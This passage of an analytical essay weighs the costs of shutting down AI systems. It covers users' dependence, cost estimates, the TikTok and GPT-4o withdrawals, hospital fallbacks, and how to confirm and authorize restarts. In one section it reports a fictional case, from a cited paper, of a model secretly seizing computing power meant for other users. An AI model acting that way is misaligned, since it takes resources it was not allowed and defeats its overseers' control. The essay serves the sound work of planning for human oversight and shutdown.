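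Doctors who learned the job without AI can therefore probably go back to working without it, at least after a few months or a year or so. Neither study tested doctors who have used AI since their first day of training, who would have no older skill to fall back on. The software in both studies does a single job and would not be affected by switching off a chatbot, so the studies are evidence about how people cope without AI rather than about what a shutdown would stop.

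### Companions

Many people also talk to AI about their lives. Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 33 percent of them had used AI for company, including 50 percent of those who used AI every day. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of the people aged 11 to 25 surveyed in four European countries had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

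Most of them have somebody else to talk to. In the median country of the Gallup survey, 93 percent had a close friend they saw in person. Young people who used AI for company reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier. If they turned to AI because they were lonely, a shutdown could take away their main source of comfort. If AI was keeping them from other people, a long shutdown might help some of them. Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, so the percentages may not hold for all young people there.

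In Elon University's survey of American adults, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 24 percent of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, 40 percent said a bit, and 36 percent said not at all. Elon defined companion users broadly, as anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of several personal purposes, including simple entertainment. They made up 27 percent of adult internet users, so about 6 or 7 percent of adult internet users would miss these conversations a lot.

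People who depend on AI may lose very different things when it is interrupted. One respondent wrote that health problems kept them isolated and that they relied on AI for their social needs. Another used it to vent suicidal feelings. Some of the harm might be hard to undo by switching products, because a new chatbot would not have the person's history. How people say they would feel is weak evidence of how they would cope, and nobody has followed a large group of AI companion users through a long, unexpected interruption.

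*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on the ChatGPT outage of December 2024, found emotional attachment and practical reliance in Reddit discussions. But people who post about an outage are probably more upset than those who don't, and that outage was short.

### Power, finance and defense

No one seems to have published a count of how many power grids, banks, hospitals or military units would lose a vital function if a particular AI model stopped. The available evidence mostly covers how widely organizations use AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter of them used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had mature arrangements for governing them. Such a survey would count an agent that drafts a power company's newsletters the same as one that helps run the grid.

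Jackson's main concern is AI that misbehaves, but his argument also applies when AI becomes unavailable. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one part's failure quickly affects the others and leaves little time to react. A power grid is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand at every moment. If a grid company used AI to predict demand, losing it for an hour would be harmless as long as staff had the last forecast and knew how to make the next one. If the AI controlled power plants directly and nobody was ready to take over, losing it for an hour could cause a blackout.

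An interruption does much less harm when people have a substitute ready. The Navy's uncrewed boats had no backup in use when Starlink failed, but Hugging Face's security staff could switch to an open model when commercial ones refused to analyze the attack. A small hospital might lack the skilled staff and suitable chips to do the same.

### A simple estimate of the cost

A rough estimate of the cost of a stop needs only three numbers:

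daily loss = users × value per user per day × share with no substitute

Suppose a service has 300 million users, and each gets a dollar's worth of benefit from it per day. If 80 percent can switch to another service, the remaining 60 million lose a total of $60 million a day. If every provider stops at once, nobody can switch, and the original 300 million users lose $300 million a day. The other providers' customers would lose their services too.

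The value of $1 a day is only an illustration. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 66 cents a day, and subscribers presumably think it is worth at least that much, but most users pay nothing. The estimated loss is proportional to the daily value, so at $3 a day every figure would triple.

| What stops | Users | Share with no substitute | Daily loss at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 50 MW barge, with enough spare capacity elsewhere | 45 million | 0% | None |
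| One 50 MW barge that is a country's only supply | 45 million | 100% | $45 million |
| One provider, when 80% can switch | 300 million | 20% | $60 million |
| One provider, when half can switch | 300 million | 50% | $150 million |
| Every provider | 300 million | 100% | $300 million |

The share of users with no substitute is the hardest number to estimate, and it depends on other companies' chips as well as on the users. At OpenAI's level of use at the end of 2025, if 240 million people switched at once, they would need about 270 MW of computing, more than five of the largest Samsung barges could supply. Fable 5's users had an easier time finding a substitute because Anthropic's chips were still running. When a whole provider stops, its chips may stop too, and its competitors may have to turn away many of its users.

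The formula also leaves out small losses among people who do switch. They have to move their files, get used to a different model and perhaps accept worse answers. Hua's results suggest that programmers lose little when the substitute is nearly as good. Switching may be harder for someone who has confided in the same chatbot for two years.

### Why an average misses the worst losses

An average of a dollar a day per user understates the harm to the few users for whom an hour matters most. Suppose 100 of the 300 million users are ambulance dispatch centers that use the service to sort emergency calls and have no backup. Each center gets ten life-threatening calls an hour, and the confusion after a sudden stop delays help long enough that one in every 200 of those callers dies. Five people would die in the first hour, but under the formula the 100 centers' combined loss for that hour would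 be about $4.

Raising the average doesn't fix this. Even at $100 a day for everyone, the centers' loss would be only about $400 an hour, while the total for ordinary users would be far too high. It is better to calculate the loss separately for each group of users and to count deaths and injuries without converting them to dollars. An authority that knew only the average would have no reason to look for the 100 centers and warn them before the stop.

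The number of users is a poor guide to whether a shutdown is safe. A chatbot with 300 million casual users may be safer to switch off than a specialized model used by 500 hospitals.

### How the loss changes over time

For ordinary work, the first hours of an interruption cost less than the formula's estimate, because people do it later. The daily loss grows after a few days as the postponed work becomes urgent, then shrinks as people find substitutes. Suppose one provider stops, causing losses of $60 million a day at first, and each week half of the people still without a substitute find one. The total after four weeks would be about $790 million, compared with $1.7 billion if nobody adapted.

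If every provider stopped, people would have to work without AI. At $300 million a day, four weeks would cost these users $8.4 billion, minus the value of the work they could still do with search engines, older software and help from colleagues. Companies that still had experienced staff would recover first. Companies that had dismissed theirs would have to hire and train people while their competitors did the same, and some might go bankrupt before they finished. These companies' losses would continue even after the AI came back.

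For safety functions, by contrast, the danger is greatest in the first minutes, before staff notice the failure and switch to manual procedures. It then falls, but can rise again if the interruption continues. A hospital can postpone routine operations for a day and ask its nurses to work double shifts for a week, but it can't do either for months.

Some harms appear only much later. If doctors detect fewer adenomas without AI, the patients will feel fine when they go home, and cancers that develop from the missed adenomas may not show up for years. Nobody would see that harm in the first weeks of a shutdown, when officials would be deciding whether to end it.

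## Keeping the system off and people served

An official who is considering a shutdown has to weigh harms like these against a danger that may never materialize. A simple rule is to stop the system if

chance of the danger × damage it would do > cost of the stop

Suppose a faulty AI system might do $10 billion of damage, and a four-week stop would prevent all of it. Stopping one provider for that long would cost about $790 million by the earlier estimate, so it would be worthwhile if the damage were at least 8 percent likely. Stopping every provider would cost about $8.4 billion, so the damage would have to be at least 84 percent likely.

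Often nobody knows how likely the danger is. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments must act against a possible extinction threat from AI even without scientific certainty. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. The principle gives less guidance when switching off the system could also kill people, for example if ambulance dispatchers lost their software.

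Officials may also wait for more certainty than the rule requires, because the public will see the patients a shutdown harmed but not the disaster it prevented. Gruetzemacher expects decision-makers to approve drastic shutdowns more readily if they know the harm will be manageable. A good substitute therefore protects users and makes officials more likely to order a shutdown.

### The argument from dependence

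*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses why people might be unable to shut down AI systems they had built. One reason is that they could come to rely on them so heavily that a shutdown would be "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

Even cautious companies may have to replace workers with cheaper AI, because competitors that do so can undercut them. But this doesn't show that companies must also give up their fallbacks. If regulators require every company in an industry to keep a fallback, none will lose customers by paying for it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend common safety rules for much the same reason.

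Next, AI systems take over essential work, such as running power grids, and build up practical knowledge that nobody has written down. People may then reasonably object that an easy off-switch makes the service less reliable, since an operator could press it by mistake or an attacker could forge the command. Perez wants the stopping mechanism to check who sent a command and whether that person is authorized to give it. The AI system should have no control over the mechanism.

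People who no longer do the work lose the ability to do it. The colonoscopy studies suggest this happens slowly, if at all, among people who learned their job before AI arrived. The loss of skill will matter more when those people retire, or sooner if their employers lay them off.

Finally, the people who depend on the system resist a shutdown. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some AI systems to attract devoted users who would fight for them, and some people to argue that AI systems have rights. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but hesitate because it has no workable alternative.

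Even if all of this happens, it is too strong to call a shutdown "impossible". Governments ordered lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic even though these caused a global recession, and a government that was equally afraid of an AI system could order a very costly shutdown. The argument does show that dependence would make people tolerate more danger before acting. By the time the danger was obvious enough for them to act, a shutdown might come too late to prevent serious harm.

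### Dependence on one system

A society can depend on something without depending on any one source of it. No modern country could do without electricity, but grid operators take individual power stations offline all the time because other stations can replace their output. A barge that serves 45 million people is more like a power station than a grid. Leading models are also partly interchangeable, as programmers found when they lost access to Fable 5.

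This reply is convincing for a single platform and usually for a single model, but it fails if the substitute has the same problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a fictional model that secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. Its developer shuts it down and will not restore earlier versions until it knows whether they would do the same. If every leading model had a similar flaw, all the substitutes could become unavailable at once.

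Sienicki and Sienicki say that a backup has to be independent of the failure it protects against. A second copy of the same model would help a hospital if a server broke, but not if the model itself were dangerous. In that case, the authorities would have to stop the second copy too.

There is little evidence on whether a leading model could stay off after people had come to rely on it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for customers to build much around it, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many products use. Fable 5 was withdrawn just as early, so it didn't settle the question either. TikTok and GPT-4o are better tests of public pressure because people had used both for much longer.

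### TikTok and GPT-4o

About 170 million Americans used the video app TikTok when a law requiring its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the US business took effect on January 19, 2025. Without a sale, app stores and hosting companies had to stop serving the app or risk fines of up to $5,000 per user, which could have totaled $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before it took effect.

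The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump. TikTok said its suppliers needed a firmer promise and shut off its US service on the evening of January 18. Trump then promised to delay the ban, and the service began to return around midday on January 19, after roughly 14 hours. On his first day in office, he ordered a 75-day delay, which he later extended several times. Apple and Google kept the app out of their US stores until February 13, so existing users got it back weeks before new ones could download it. ByteDance moved the US business into a joint venture in January 2026 and kept just under 20 percent of it.

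The TikTok blackout showed that a company can cut off 170 million people overnight. The ban didn't last because the new president, Trump, chose not to enforce it, and public pressure was only part of his reason. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but by 2024 he was using the app to campaign, and he credited it with helping him win young voters.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without any government involvement. On August 7, 2025, it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's main model, from the app. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. The model kept running throughout, and software companies could still use it in their own products.

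OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in 2026. It gave two weeks' notice and said that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. Some users protested again, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13.

| Case | Who stopped it | Warning | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, January 2025 | TikTok, because of a US law | Almost nine months | Other video apps, without the users' followers | Back after about 14 hours |
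| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI, by choice | None | GPT-5, which some users disliked | Back within days for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI, by choice | Two weeks | Newer models that nearly everyone already used | Removed as planned |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, because of a US order | Hours | Opus 4.8 | Back after 19 days, with a new safeguard |

Warning was not enough to make a stop last. TikTok's users had far more of it than anyone else, and the app still came back. The incentives of whoever could reverse the stop mattered more. Trump could please millions of voters, and OpenAI could keep its subscribers. Neither believed that bringing the product back would cause a disaster. But the US government saw Fable 5 as a security threat and kept the restrictions until Anthropic had changed its safeguards.

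A shutdown after a visible catastrophe would therefore probably last longer than TikTok's. A precautionary shutdown would be harder to maintain, because users would feel the loss every day while the danger remained a prediction. GPT-4o's second withdrawal suggests that moving nearly all users to an alternative first would reduce the pressure to restore the system.

### Preparing for a stop

Most of the work of making a shutdown tolerable has to happen before anything goes wrong. The operator should ask its larger customers what would happen if the service disappeared for a minute, an hour, a day or a week. It can then rank uses by how much harm losing them would cause, so a small clinic may rank above a customer that pays a thousand times as much.

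With that ranking, the operator may be able to limit the dangerous part of a service and leave the rest running. In 2023, before agents were common, O'Brien and colleagues adapted incident response from cybersecurity and listed measures a developer could combine. The list is still useful, but it applies only to models whose developer controls access, not to those with openly published weights.

| Measure | Example | When it may be enough |
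|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some accounts, or admit only approved ones | A few people are misusing the model |
| Limit the rate | Cap the number of requests per hour | The harm depends on volume, as with mass disinformation |
| Remove abilities | Filter answers, or stop agents from using other software | One ability is dangerous |
| Forbid some uses | Bar the model from high-stakes work | The model is too unreliable for that work |
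| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Nothing milder contains the danger |

Starting with the mildest measure makes sense only if the danger grows slowly. An operator whose agents are breaking into other companies' computers should stop them immediately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic limits for failures that develop faster than people can react, and manual controls for dangers nobody foresaw. In their fictional case of the model that takes other users' computing power, the staff on duty discover the problem at 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep, and the plan lets the team leader order a shutdown without waking anyone.

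Approved users can sometimes keep access after everyone else has lost it. This would let an emergency service move to its backup in an orderly way. But in another fictional case, the developer rejects this option because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

Critical users need a fallback that does not rely on the same model. Jackson recommends that infrastructure companies keep the ability to return to older software or manual operation. He also wants them to include AI failures in their existing plans for storms and power cuts.

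Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorizing payments or supplying water. Each industry would have its own minimum. Perez finds no such duty in the American rules on emergency planning for health data, power grids and banks. The AI Kill Switch Act would only have Homeland Security consider requiring backups. Perez also says the authority in charge should be able to work without the AI systems it may have to stop.

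A fallback can't undo what an agent did just before the shutdown, so Perez proposes a delay before certain actions become final. A bank could hold a large transfer, and an office could recover deleted files. The law would make exceptions where waiting was dangerous. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records where no agent could alter them, and practice restoring the records from those copies.

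The developer should tell critical customers about a shutdown first, contacting them directly, then tell other businesses, and reach individual users by email or a public announcement, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. Customers' contracts should allow for emergency stops, because a promise of near-constant availability gives the developer a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back too soon.

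Companies also need to rehearse, because people don't always use a switch that is available. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed that button, but staff who must recognize a misbehaving AI system and switch a hospital to its backup have a much harder job.

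A useful rehearsal would be to turn the AI off for an hour, at an announced time at first and later without warning. This would show whether the backup starts and whether newer employees can do the work without the AI. An organization that can't get through the hour learns that it depends on the system while it still has time to train people.

Shutting the system down may require several companies to act together. Perez compares this to the fight against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything". Perez proposes a shutdown plan, agreed before the system goes into use, that would bind every company whose help is needed. For a floating data center, those companies would include the platform owner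 and the satellite provider.

### A hospital network and a chat app on one barge

Suppose a 50 MW barge has two customers. A chat app uses 49 MW to serve about 44 million people. A hospital network uses the remaining 1 MW to sort emergency patients by urgency, check drug doses and draft discharge letters. Both run the same model, and its developer finds a flaw that lets outsiders take over the model's agents.

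The hospitals have already ranked their uses of AI by urgency. They can't go more than a few minutes without sorting emergency patients. Pharmacists can take over the dose checks within an hour, and the letters can wait for days. If sorting patients takes a tenth of the hospitals' computing, a backup for it needs about 100 kW, less than one of Nvidia's recent server racks draws. The hospitals rent that capacity on land and run another developer's model on it. Their nurses also practice sorting patients on paper every month.

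| Time after the decision | Chat app | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Agents stop; short text answers continue at a fifth of normal traffic | Emergency sorting moves to the backup; nurses use paper until it passes a test |
| 10 minutes | Users see a notice with the closing time and numbers for crisis lines | Pharmacists start taking over the dose checks |
| 30 minutes | The app closes | Staff postpone the letters |
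| 60 minutes | Stays closed | The last connection ends; the operator powers down the servers |

If the danger is proportional to traffic, serving the hospitals for an extra hour adds little risk. They use 2 percent of the barge's computing, so that hour is as risky as running the whole barge normally for 72 seconds. Running the chat app at reduced traffic for half an hour adds the equivalent of about six minutes. Leaving everything on until the hospitals were ready would have added the risk of a full hour of normal operation.

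This calculation fails if attackers need only one working account. The operator would then have to disconnect the hospitals immediately, and nurses would rely on paper until the digital backup was running. Nurses should therefore practice working on paper even though they have a backup.

If the hospitals ran a different model without the flaw, the operator would only need to stop the chat app's servers. Jackson warns that a data center may have trouble identifying which customer's AI system is misbehaving, and recommends building in a way to act on one system without turning everything off. A fleet of wave-powered nodes could make this easier. The hospitals' 1 MW would take five of Panthalassa's planned Ocean 4 nodes. If the owner reserved those five for the hospitals, it could power down the rest of the fleet.

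### Confirming that the system is off

Perez notes that the EU's AI Act specifies whom companies must notify when they suspend a system, but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. An authority should decide in advance what proof it will accept, and the right proof depends on what it wants to shut down.

The best evidence that a platform has shut down is the chips' power consumption. A wave node's turbine may keep turning after the chips stop, so a generator reading would prove little. Inspectors who reach the platform could lock the chips' power switches off and attach numbered seals so they could detect any tampering on a later visit.

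Outsiders can check a service shutdown by sending test requests, as Simon Willison did with Fable 5. But one error message is weak evidence that the service is off. If the operator missed a server that still receives one request in a thousand, testers would need to send about 3,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. They should send them from different accounts and countries, and also through other companies that resell the model. Even then, they would miss a private copy that takes no requests from the public.

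Shutting down a model requires a list of every known copy, including later versions trained from the original, and confirmation from each company holding a copy that it has stopped running it. The authority should check again after a week or two, because the first list may be incomplete, as OpenAI's was after the Hugging Face attack. If the weights are public, the authority can confirm only that the large hosting companies have stopped.

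Stopping an AI agent requires an additional check, because actions it started may still be under way. Perez lists six places where someone could stop an agent: the model, the agent's connections to other software, the server running the agent, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Wherever the operator stops it, investigators need its logs to find those actions, and a sudden power cut can damage the logs.

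The developer usually knows its system best but also gains the most from a quick restart. Perez wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and safety tests and to challenge the developer's findings. Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but no law requires it.

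Hospitals and other users may notice problems the developer missed. Under Perez's proposals, the European rules would give these users access to the developer's testing records. Users would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time, instead of telling the developer first. If a user provided credible evidence, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

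### Who may restart it

Perez found no law or policy that specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart or what evidence that person needs. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies neither, and it sets no time limit on a shutdown order. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, the conditions for a restart, and who may certify that the operator has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority that issued it showed again that it was necessary.

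Automatic expiry would protect a company from an order based on weak evidence, as Anthropic believed the Fable 5 order was. It could also allow a dangerous system to return because an official missed a deadline or lost interest. O'Brien and colleagues put the burden on the developer instead. They set an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, and would prefer outside auditors to test the repair. If no repair is reliable enough, the developer should retire the model.

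If an authority orders the system shut down on suspicion, the order should expire unless the authority finds better evidence. Once investigators establish that the system did serious harm or was about to, it should stay off until the developer shows that the repair works.

Medicine already has a procedure for restarting paused trials. When a volunteer in a vaccine trial becomes seriously ill, the company may pause the trial while an independent safety board investigates. The board recommends whether to resume, and regulators can accept the recommendation or ask for more information. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to resume one of its COVID-19 vaccine trials. A worldwide AI service could face similar delays, which is another reason for critical users to have a fallback that can last for weeks.

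Which users return first should depend on what went wrong. If the danger was misuse by the public, trusted organizations can return first, as some did with Mythos 5. If the model was unreliable, the operator should start with users who would lose little from a second failure. On the barge, a small share of the chat app's users would get the repaired model first. The hospitals would stay on their backup until the repaired model had run without trouble for some time, because moving emergency patients to a system that might fail again would be riskier than waiting.
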